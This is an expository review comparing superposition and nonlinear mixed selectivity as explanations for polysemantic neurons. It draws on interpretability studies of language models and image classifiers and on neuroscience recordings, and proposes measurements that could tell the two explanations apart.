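Dictionaries also leave out a good deal of what the network uses. Researchers can test this by replacing the residual stream at one layer with a dictionary's reconstruction of it. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), even with the best dictionaries of the time, the model then usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The missing part could contain more features of the same kind, or structure that does not consist of sparse features.

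Researchers who work with dictionaries still generally start from superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe a transformer's neurons as polysemantic because each neuron's activity contributes to several features in a way that depends on the context. But neurons had meanwhile done better than expected in a direct comparison with sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the parts of a language model that cause a particular output, and found that MLP neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from the autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from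 city to state.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

A network can also have polysemantic neurons when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The rotated features in the first section are one example. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues describe another, which they call incidental polysemanticity, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023).

Their network resembles the toy models but has more neurons than features, and training encourages it to represent each feature with few neurons. Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. The largest of these weights tends to grow while the others shrink, so each feature ends up on the neuron where its weight was largest at the start. Sometimes two features end up on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature raises the readout of the other, and training pushes them apart. If the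 signs are opposite, the ReLU in the decoder removes the interference, so nothing in training pushes them apart.

The expected number of such pairs is easy to estimate. With n features and m neurons there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m and has opposite signs half the time, which gives about

n²/(4m)

lasting pairs. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons this is about four, although there are 16 neurons for every feature. With 256 neurons, exactly enough for one each, it is about 64. Extra width reduces incidental polysemanticity only gradually, whereas superposition should become unnecessary once every feature can have its own neuron.

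In language models, an observer may also mistake one word for two concepts. A neuron that responds to "bank" in stories about rivers and in stories about money looks polysemantic to anyone comparing the topics. If it ignores "shore" and "lender", it probably represents the word rather than either meaning, and a word is a single feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps the model produce "John" both in the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and as the name of the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, did not mention John.

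These explanations don't exclude superposition, and one network could have polysemantic neurons of every kind.

### Did researchers misread the image models?

Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found the car circuit in 2019. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. If the network were storing the car signal in the dog neurons to save space, some later neuron would have to recover it, and Cammarata says that none does. Cammarata has also never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

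Cammarata has also reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron and now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had seen no common element in the images they optimized to excite the neuron, but a V shape would be easy to overlook there. Unlike the older explanation, the new one predicts that V-shaped parts of other objects should excite the neuron and that a cat's face should excite it less if someone edits the V out.

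Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron's response spreads from one thing to something closely related, and then to something less closely related. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might consider "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, although each step was small. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and found that their responses spread in this way.

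The theory of superposition does not predict such a chain of associations. If a network combines features because they rarely occur together, it should often combine unrelated ones. But recursive generalization is hard to refute, because some chain links almost any two concepts. A fair test would require predicting which concepts a neuron will spread to before it does, or comparing the real chains with chains between randomly chosen concepts.

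The most informative experiment studied the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons had not changed, a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret.

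Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range in size. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated features, the smallest networks should have the most mixed neurons. Cammarata found instead that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one would have separate neurons for specific kinds.

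This is less of a problem for the theory of superposition than it may seem, because toy networks without room for two correlated features sometimes stored only their sum, and different kinds of car are correlated in most respects that matter to a classifier. The last layer is also a likely place to find neurons that respond to only one thing, since InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and sorts pictures into about a thousand classes, which leaves room for one neuron per class. The experiment is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for this layer, but a language model may have to represent far more things relative to its number of neurons.

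The same news summary reports that some other researchers called the essay a major moment, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of understanding. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's claim, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without understanding how they work together.

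### What activates a neuron in a language model?

For language models, much of the disagreement comes from combining three questions: what activates a neuron, what the neuron contributes to later layers, and whether a layer has more features than neurons. To see how the answers can differ, it helps to know how neurons in most current language models work. Such a neuron reads the residual stream x through two sets of weights, g and u, and its activity is

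a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second determines the sign and much of the strength of the neuron's activity. Unlike a ReLU neuron, this neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately.

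In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The new percentages depend on what counts as one feature and on how weak a response is counted. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata says that including weaker activity tends to add related things rather than arbitrary ones. The claim matters because some neurons in the toy models had one large weight and several smaller ones, and seemed to respond to only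 one feature if one checked only their strongest responses.

If weak activity has little effect on the model's predictions, the objection is much less convincing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activity above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

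Whether 2.9% is small depends on the measure. One fair measure is the one Bushnaq used to judge dictionaries, which is how much less computing power would produce an equally poor model. If the loss starts at 2.00, a 2.9% rise takes it to about 2.06. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred language models in 2022, about 1.69 of that loss is unavoidable, so the avoidable part rises from 0.31 to 0.37. That is roughly what one would expect from a model trained with a third of the computing power. The conversion is rough because the law describes other models and other text, but it suggests that the weak activity still helps the model predict text.

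To learn why each neuron fires, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Some neurons were truly polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuits avoids some arguments about whether two topics are related, but it also changes the question, because two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both.

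AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used them to tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, for example, so a description of a neuron that responds to Colorado and tornadoes could leave out the tornadoes and lose little accuracy. In the second test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity token by token. The simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have. In the third, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is the most convincing of the three results, since a badly wrong description would probably have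 produced weaker responses.

A neuron could still respond to a second feature mainly in unusual text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The choice of text matters for safety researchers, who often want to explain behaviour that the usual texts don't produce. It also matters for superposition because, according to the theory, features that share neurons occur rarely.

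### How many neurons does a model need for each token?

Tigges and colleagues got their sparsity results from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether those results hold more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they have no separate experts, and six were mixtures of experts. The test reversed the earlier procedure by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model had to keep on each token.

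Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four dense families, though by very different amounts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
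| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The average number of neurons needed per layer rose only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

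The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse when one counts all its active neurons. It has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

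In two other mixtures of experts, the router accounted for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If a router sends an expert only a few kinds of token, the expert's neurons will seem specialized because they never receive anything else. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This explanation may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

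These numbers are not enough to support the claim in the post's title. A model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each had a single clear meaning, or only ten that were all polysemantic. The results do show that a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable. A separate follow-up study is planned to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

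### What does a neuron contribute?

A neuron's effect on later layers is much simpler than the list of things that activate it. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), an MLP neuron adds its activity times one fixed vector w to the residual stream. If the neuron fires for two unrelated inputs, it adds the same vector for both, and only the strength and sign can differ. Either both inputs need the same output, as with the two Johns, or the vector carries more than one concept and other neurons have to compensate for the part that doesn't apply to the current input.

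Superposition can produce the second arrangement. In the toy network with five neurons and ten features, each feature activates a different pair of neurons. Suppose each neuron adds the output directions of all four of its features. When the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is present, both neurons add its direction, giving it strength 2. Each also adds the directions of its three other features, so six absent features appear with strength 1. A later neuron with a threshold of 1.5 still identifies the right feature. The five neurons therefore handle ten features, but each contributes four concepts whenever it fires.

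Shone and Dunlap looked for such contributions by interpreting neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that ordinary MLP neurons don't follow the five-neuron arrangement. It is weaker evidence against a version in which a neuron adds only a little of each of a hundred concepts, because such a vector would be much harder to interpret than one that clearly contains two.

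Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training, and detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

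Turner and colleagues describe each neuron as contributing to several features depending on the context. The results seem to contradict this, but both descriptions could be correct, because Turner and colleagues mean features in a dictionary, which can be much narrower than the concepts in an output vector. For example, a neuron that always adds "John" could contribute to one dictionary feature for password crackers and another for the Gospels. The descriptions would then differ only on whether the neuron has one function or two.

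### Are there more features than neurons?

None of these measurements gives the number of features in a layer. Even if every pole is clean, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, because each neuron has two poles. A layer of 1,000 neurons with an unrelated feature at each pole would represent 2,000 features in opposite pairs. This is superposition, and it is the simplest arrangement in the toy models. Real layers may not have a feature at every pole. The "John" neuron, for example, has an open gate only when its activity is negative, so only one of its poles seems to have much effect.

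In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

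Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream (4,096). Together, the layers have 458,752 neurons, or 112 for each dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, most of their output vectors would have to overlap. Goodfire's results are therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream.

Because features overlap in the stream, one feature's output may align slightly with the direction that an unrelated feature reads. The weights then seem to connect the two, even though the connection has no purpose. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, their group had found that many such connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. To study this in a simpler setting, they trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much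 it affects the output and whether the effect helps.

The residual stream can also keep only a limited number of contributions separate. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, but its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. No decoder could recover that many independent contributions from 5,376 numbers, with or without superposition. Therefore, either many neurons contribute to the same features, or later layers don't need to tell their contributions apart. In both cases, a neuron that responds to one feature is often only part of a larger group.

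Linsefors also cites a study by Goodfire that split a language model's parameters into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons, whereas superposition in those layers would suggest more. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the method finds every component, since a method that merges rare components would produce a low count even if superposition were common.

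Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, which is possible if several neurons for related concepts can produce a fact together. Among 1,000 neurons there are about 166 million different groups of three. Shone and Dunlap found evidence of something like this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature. If it does, a layer can easily have more features than neurons even when every neuron is easy to interpret.

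The count also assumes that a feature is a direction in activity space. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) advises researchers not to rely on this assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a language model perform a different task at each of four strengths when added to the model's activity. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that produced one task each when added separately and a third, unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model does by itself. But they show that different distances along one direction can make later layers carry out different tasks, in which case the number of directions would not equal the number of features.

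## Which measurements would tell the two apart?

Researchers can't list every feature that a brain area or a language model represents, so they can't directly check whether the features outnumber the neurons. They have to measure something else for which the two explanations predict different results. Hardly any experiments have been designed to compare the explanations, so most of these predictions are untested inferences from the theories. Some of the most obvious tests also don't work.

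### Are the responses additive?

The additivity check from the first section looks promising because neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity fail it by definition. In the toy models of superposition, the hidden values h = Wf have linear mixed selectivity instead, which adds no dimensions beyond those of the features.

But h = Wf describes activity before any nonlinearity, and researchers usually record neurons after one. Suppose a neuron stores two features in opposite directions, so that its total input is f₁ − f₂:

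| Features present | Input: f₁ − f₂ | Output: ReLU(f₁ − f₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The input passes the check (0 − 1 − (−1) + 0 = 0), but the output fails it (0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1). An analysis of variance, a standard test of whether variables combine additively, would show an interaction between the two features. A neuroscientist would therefore classify the neuron as having nonlinear mixed selectivity, even if the network uses it only to store two features in too little space.

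An interaction therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Additive responses don't either, because the two rotated neurons in the first section respond additively without any superposition.

The two explanations differ in how many features the whole population represents and in what later neurons do with its activity, so looking more closely at a single neuron would not help much. The randomly connected neurons that solved exclusive-or in the second section took a weighted sum of their inputs and applied a threshold, as neurons in a superposed layer do. One of them can be identical to a neuron in such a layer.

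### Looking for interactions with a brain scanner

Researchers can look for interactions without electrodes by using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, Taylor and Xu (2024) used it to look for interactions between what 13 people saw and what they were doing.

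The participants viewed blocks of pictures from eight categories, such as faces, cats and chairs. In one task they pressed a button if a picture came from the wrong category, and in the other they pressed it if the same picture appeared twice in a row. Taylor and Xu analysed only the blocks that required no response, so the pictures were of the same kind in both tasks.

Their method, pattern difference decoding, applies the additivity check to many voxels at once. Suppose that in the first task, the response to cats minus the response to chairs is 3 in one voxel and 1 in another, written (3, 1). If the effects of category and task add, the difference in the second task is also (3, 1), apart from noise. If it is reliably something else, such as (1, 3), a classifier can learn to identify the task from the difference, which shows that category and task interact.

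The classifier did better than chance in a ventral visual region that responds to object shapes and in four regions of the parietal cortex. It did not do better than chance in the early visual areas as a group, but the difference between these areas and the others was not statistically significant. The interaction was also much weaker than the separate signals for category and task. Taylor and Xu note that neurons in one voxel may respond most strongly to different combinations and cancel each other out, in which case the scanner would not detect most of the mixing.

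Scans could also show mixing where there is none. Blood flow does not increase in exact proportion to neural activity, so additive neurons could produce a non-additive signal. Taylor and Xu argue against this because four regions represented both category and task without showing a significant interaction. But in two of those regions, six of the 13 participants individually showed a significant interaction, as many as in the ventral region that passed the group test, which weakens the argument. Taylor and Xu also rescaled each pattern to remove differences in overall response, and dividing patterns by different amounts can itself make additive responses look slightly non-additive.

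The study also explains why poor cross-condition generalization, which researchers sometimes take as a sign of nonlinear mixing, is unreliable evidence for it. A classifier's accuracy can drop in a new context even when the responses are perfectly additive, for instance because that context is noisier. Accuracy can also stay high despite an interaction, if the patterns remain on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary.

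### How the experiment changes the result

Taylor and Xu presented every category equally often in both tasks. This is good practice for detecting interactions, but superposition works because features seldom occur together, and this design removes that condition.

Suppose two features each appear in 5% of natural inputs, independently of each other. They appear together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. A balanced factorial experiment shows every combination of present and absent equally often, so the two features appear together in 25% of trials, 100 times as often as in natural inputs.

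This changes what a researcher would conclude about the same neurons:

| | Natural inputs | Balanced experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with both features | 0.25% | 25% |
| Share of the variance of ReLU(f₁ − f₂) due to the interaction | 5% | 33% |
| Variance of each feature that a ReLU decoder recovers from f₁ − f₂ | 95% | 0% |

The second row comes from splitting the neuron's response into its best additive fit and a remainder. The remainder is small for natural inputs because the neuron deviates from additivity mainly when both features are present, which is rare. The third row uses the formula 1 − p/(1 − p) from the section on superposition, with p = 0.05 for natural inputs and p = 0.5 for the balanced experiment. The neuron looks almost additive and the code works well with natural inputs, but in the balanced experiment the neuron has a strong interaction and the code looks useless.

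Part of the contrast between brains and artificial networks could therefore come from how researchers study them. Neuroscientists mostly use balanced designs, while interpretability researchers mostly use natural text and images. A fair comparison would give the same population of neurons both kinds of input. The balanced trials would show how the neurons respond to combinations of features, and the natural inputs would show how well a readout can recover each feature in normal use.

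This is feasible for artificial networks but difficult for animals. If each feature is present in one input in a thousand, the two occur together once in a million inputs. An animal that saw one picture per second would wait about 12 days for a single example.

### Do the features that share a neuron occur together?

The explanations also differ on which features should share a neuron. Superposition causes the least interference when the features rarely occur together, and the toy networks tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Nonlinear mixing is useful only if the animal encounters combinations of the features and has to respond to them. A researcher could therefore list the features that excite a neuron and count how often pairs of them occur together in natural data. Repeating the count with equally common features taken from different neurons would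 give the rate expected by chance.

A famous neuron that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston has more than one possible explanation. Researchers once took such cells as candidates for neurons dedicated to one person, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that this one also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The two actresses often appear together, whereas superposition should combine features that don't. The neuron may instead represent the sitcom, in which case it responds to a single feature. Toy networks with limited capacity also sometimes stored only the sum of two correlated features, which would produce the same responses.

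Features that never occur together may share a neuron because sharing saves energy, rather than because there are too few neurons. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that have more neurons than variables, must preserve the variables exactly, and use as little activity as possible. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a neuron that represents a variable with negative values needs a baseline rate high enough to keep its total from falling below zero. Mixing two variables saves energy if it allows a lower baseline.

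For example, let two variables take the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, so they are never both at an extreme. Two pure neurons with rates s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 have an average energy of 3, where energy is the sum of the squared rates. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

a₁ = (s₁ + s₂ + 1)/√2

a₂ = (s₁ − s₂ + 1)/√2

These mixed neurons carry the same information with an average energy of 2. Now suppose the variables are always at an extreme, with the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Pure neurons then use less energy, 4 on average, than the mixed neurons, which need a higher baseline and use 6.

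Dorrell and colleagues found that whether neurons mix two features depends mainly on which extreme values of the features can occur together, and much less on how correlated the features are. They use this to explain two recordings of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as a rat moves. In one experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed all day, and the cells came to respond to both position and reward. In the other, periods with a fixed reward location alternated with periods of randomly placed food, and the cells continued to represent only position. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only the first made some combinations impossible. When they simulated the task, each of the network's neurons responded to only one feature unless the rewards were fixed in every room.

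The simulation reproduces both results, but the recordings came first, so they are not an independent test of the theory. A new experiment could introduce a forbidden combination on a small share of trials. The energy explanation predicts that mixed neurons should separate, unless the combination is too rare to affect the network. Superposition predicts little change while the combination stays rare. Features that are either absent or present also offer no comparable energy saving, because a neuron for each can already be silent when its feature is absent.

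Apparent mixing can also come from a variable that nobody measured. In another simulation, Dorrell and colleagues had a network track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both, although these neurons represented only the third.

### Why dimensionality cannot reveal superposition

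Measuring how many dimensions a population uses is not enough to detect superposition, because superposition depends on how the number of features compares with the number of dimensions. Activity space has one axis per neuron, so a layer of 100 neurons has at most 100 dimensions, whether it represents 50 features or 50,000.

The participation ratio can be the same with and without superposition, as the pentagon from the section on superposition shows. If its five features are independent and vary equally, activity varies equally in every direction of the plane, and the participation ratio is 2. Two such features at right angles also give 2. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that the participation ratio and a related measure, effective rank, count the important dimensions but not the features that share them.

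Dimensionality is more useful for testing nonlinear mixing, and Rigotti and colleagues used it this way in the prefrontal cortex. It could also count against superposition if activity across a wide range of natural inputs left many dimensions unused, because the network would then have room to separate its features. This inference is risky because rare features add little variance, so a researcher could mistake their dimensions for unused ones.

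Even the ratio of dimensions to neurons is hard to measure. When responses are averaged, the number of conditions also limits how many dimensions can be found. The main analysis in *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex* could find at most 192 dimensions, because it had 192 averaged responses. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas* estimates that dimensionality grows more slowly than the number of neurons in larger recordings, so the ratio falls as researchers record more cells. The result also depends on how they choose the cells. According to *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, dimensionality levels off if the sample is random, but it can seem to grow without limit if nearby neurons have similar functions and researchers sample one region at a time.

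The number of dimensions can also depend on how dimensionality is defined. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, describes recordings of more than 100 grid cells whose activity mostly occupied about six dimensions. Within those six, the activity lay on a doughnut-shaped surface, which has only two dimensions. For mixed selectivity, the relevant number is six, because a linear readout works with those six dimensions.

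Whether neurons fall into types is another possible clue, but it may add little to a measurement of dimensionality. *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) proved that in a class of recurrent networks the number of dimensions determines the number of types. Mixtures that looked random arose in these networks only when activity was high-dimensional. If real circuits work similarly, high dimensionality and a lack of types are not independent evidence.

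### Why can't a task with three variables settle the matter?

Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 neurons during a task with three variables. The monkey also has to represent its surroundings, its body, other monkeys and everything it has learned before, partly with the same neurons. The recordings show how the population represents the three task variables but not how many other features it represents, so they can't establish that neurons outnumber features.

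Suppose a brain area has 100 neurons and stores 1,000 features in overlapping directions. If an experimenter varies three of those features, each with two levels, there are eight conditions, so the averaged activity spans at most eight dimensions and the other 92 look unused. The remaining 997 features either stay constant or vary independently of the task, and averaging over trials removes most of the variation they cause.

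The interference would still affect individual trials, where it would look like noise. If the feature directions are random and 25 other features are present, they disturb the readout of a task variable from 100 neurons by about √(25/100) = 0.5 times the strength of its signal. An experiment could test this by recording the same neurons in a bare room and in one with more going on. The readout should be noisier in the second room, and the extra noise should point along the directions that represent the other things there. Arousal and attention would also differ between the rooms and could affect the noise, so only the direction of the extra noise would be convincing evidence.

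A simple task can make an area look low-dimensional. In *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex*, three quantities, the two coordinates of the target and the maximum speed, were enough to describe the planning of a reach. The paper suggests that the low dimensionality may come from the task and reaching around obstacles might reveal more dimensions.

Training also affects measured dimensionality. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from monkeys as they learned, from the first session on, to predict a reward from the exclusive-or of a colour and a shape. The dimensionality of prefrontal activity fell as they learned. The monkeys presumably had at least as many other things to remember afterwards, so the fall is little evidence about the total demand on the area.

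### Coding level

The second section described why a coding level near 0.1 is often best when a readout has to tell random patterns apart. It might seem that superposition, which depends on rare features, should produce much lower values. But a neuron that responds to several rare features is active more often than any one of them. In the toy network with five neurons and ten features, each neuron responded to four features that were present in 4% of inputs. If any of the four activates it, it is active in

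1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

of inputs, which is close to the optimum for nonlinear mixing. If the features were ten times rarer and the neuron responded to ten times as many, the figure would still be about 15%.

The coding level also depends heavily on the experiment. If an experimenter presented each of the neuron's four features independently on half the trials, the neuron would be active on about 94% of all trials. The measurement is useful for comparing neurons under the same conditions, but it is probably the weakest way to distinguish the two explanations.

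### What happens when a network gets wider?

In theory, adding neurons while keeping the features the same separates the two explanations more clearly. If a layer represents ten variables with two levels each, ten neurons are enough to give each variable its own, so a wider layer should not need superposition. Nonlinear mixing can keep adding dimensions up to 1,023, not counting the offset. Between 10 and 1,023 neurons, superposition therefore predicts less mixing as the layer grows, while dimensionality expansion predicts that new neurons should mix the variables in new ways.

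Shi and colleagues describe two experiments that tested the prediction about superposition in small networks with known features. In the first, Stevinson and colleagues studied classifiers that represent several classes in a narrow layer. Because the classes overlapped there, small, carefully chosen changes to the input could fool the classifiers. When the layer had one dimension per class, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In the second, Kong and colleagues split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections constant. On tasks that required combining true-or-false inputs, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, most of all where many features had shared a neuron.

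Widening a large network changes its features, because it can use the new neurons to represent things it previously ignored. It could then be just as crowded as before. Cammarata trained image classifiers across a 300-fold range in size, and the larger ones mainly had narrower concepts, which makes it hard to compare how crowded they were.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. Among language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, those with ten times as many neurons had only three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others remained unselective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which the most important features get selective neurons and the rest stay in superposition.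 But that model assumes more features than neurons at every size, so its success is weak evidence for that assumption.

Experimenters cannot easily add neurons to a brain area, but they can train the animal on more tasks. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, training on many unrelated tasks should turn some pure neurons into mixed ones, even when no task requires combining variables. Learning one task that does require combining variables should have little effect on crowding but strengthen nonlinear mixing of those variables. Testing this would require following the same neurons for a long time, and their responses can change for reasons other than training.

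### What can a readout recover?

A weighted sum with a threshold can be enough under either explanation, so the type of readout does not tell them apart. The quantities the readout can recover are more informative. Under nonlinear mixed selectivity, the important quantities are combinations of features, because the mixed neurons have already done the nonlinear part of the computation. If the neurons are in superposition, the individual features matter instead, and the readout should make characteristic errors.

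For example, if a population represents two rare features in opposite directions, a ReLU decoder estimates their values much better than a weighted sum does. If adding a ReLU greatly improved the estimate of a simple, known feature, that would be evidence of superposition. But the ReLU could also help because the population represents the feature along a curve, as with the days of the week. And if the readout only has to detect the feature, adding a ReLU may not improve it at all.

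Errors should also increase with the number of other features present, as in the comparison between the bare and the rich room. If every feature had a perpendicular direction, adding more features would not increase errors. This test is practical for language models and image classifiers but harder to interpret in brains, where neurons often average their responses to two objects, which weakens both signals whether or not the area uses superposition.

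The most specific prediction is that, under superposition, two features represented in opposite directions cancel out when both are present, producing the same activity as when neither is. In the exclusive-or example, by contrast, the neurons' activity differs across all four conditions. A researcher who finds an interaction could therefore check whether it separates the conditions or merges them. Merging would favour superposition, although the activity of neurons outside the recorded sample might still differ between the merged conditions.

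### Measuring how much superposition there is

One proposed measure of the degree of superposition is the packing degree, which Shi and colleagues define as the number of features that a given type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. It can exceed 1 only if feature directions overlap. For two rare features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with a linear decoder that has to explain more than half the variance.

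Their second measure, the superposition benefit, is the reduction in error compared with the best code of the same width whose directions don't overlap. If the two features are each present in 10% of inputs, the best such code stores one and uses the average for the other, with an error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Storing the features in opposite directions, with the best possible decoder, gives a total error of about 0.02, so the benefit is about 0.07. Both measures directly quantify what a researcher would want to know, but calculating them requires a list of the features.

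Bereska and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a sparse autoencoder to estimate the features. They calculate the share pᵢ of the dictionary's total activity that comes from each entry and then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

ψ = e^H / N

where N is the number of neurons. If 200 entries have equal shares, e^H is 200, and a layer of 100 neurons has ψ = 2. Bereska and colleagues interpret values above 1 as superposition. In toy networks the measure agreed well with the known structure, with a correlation of 0.94. It stayed at or below 1 in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, probably because their inputs were not sparse, and this fits the theory.

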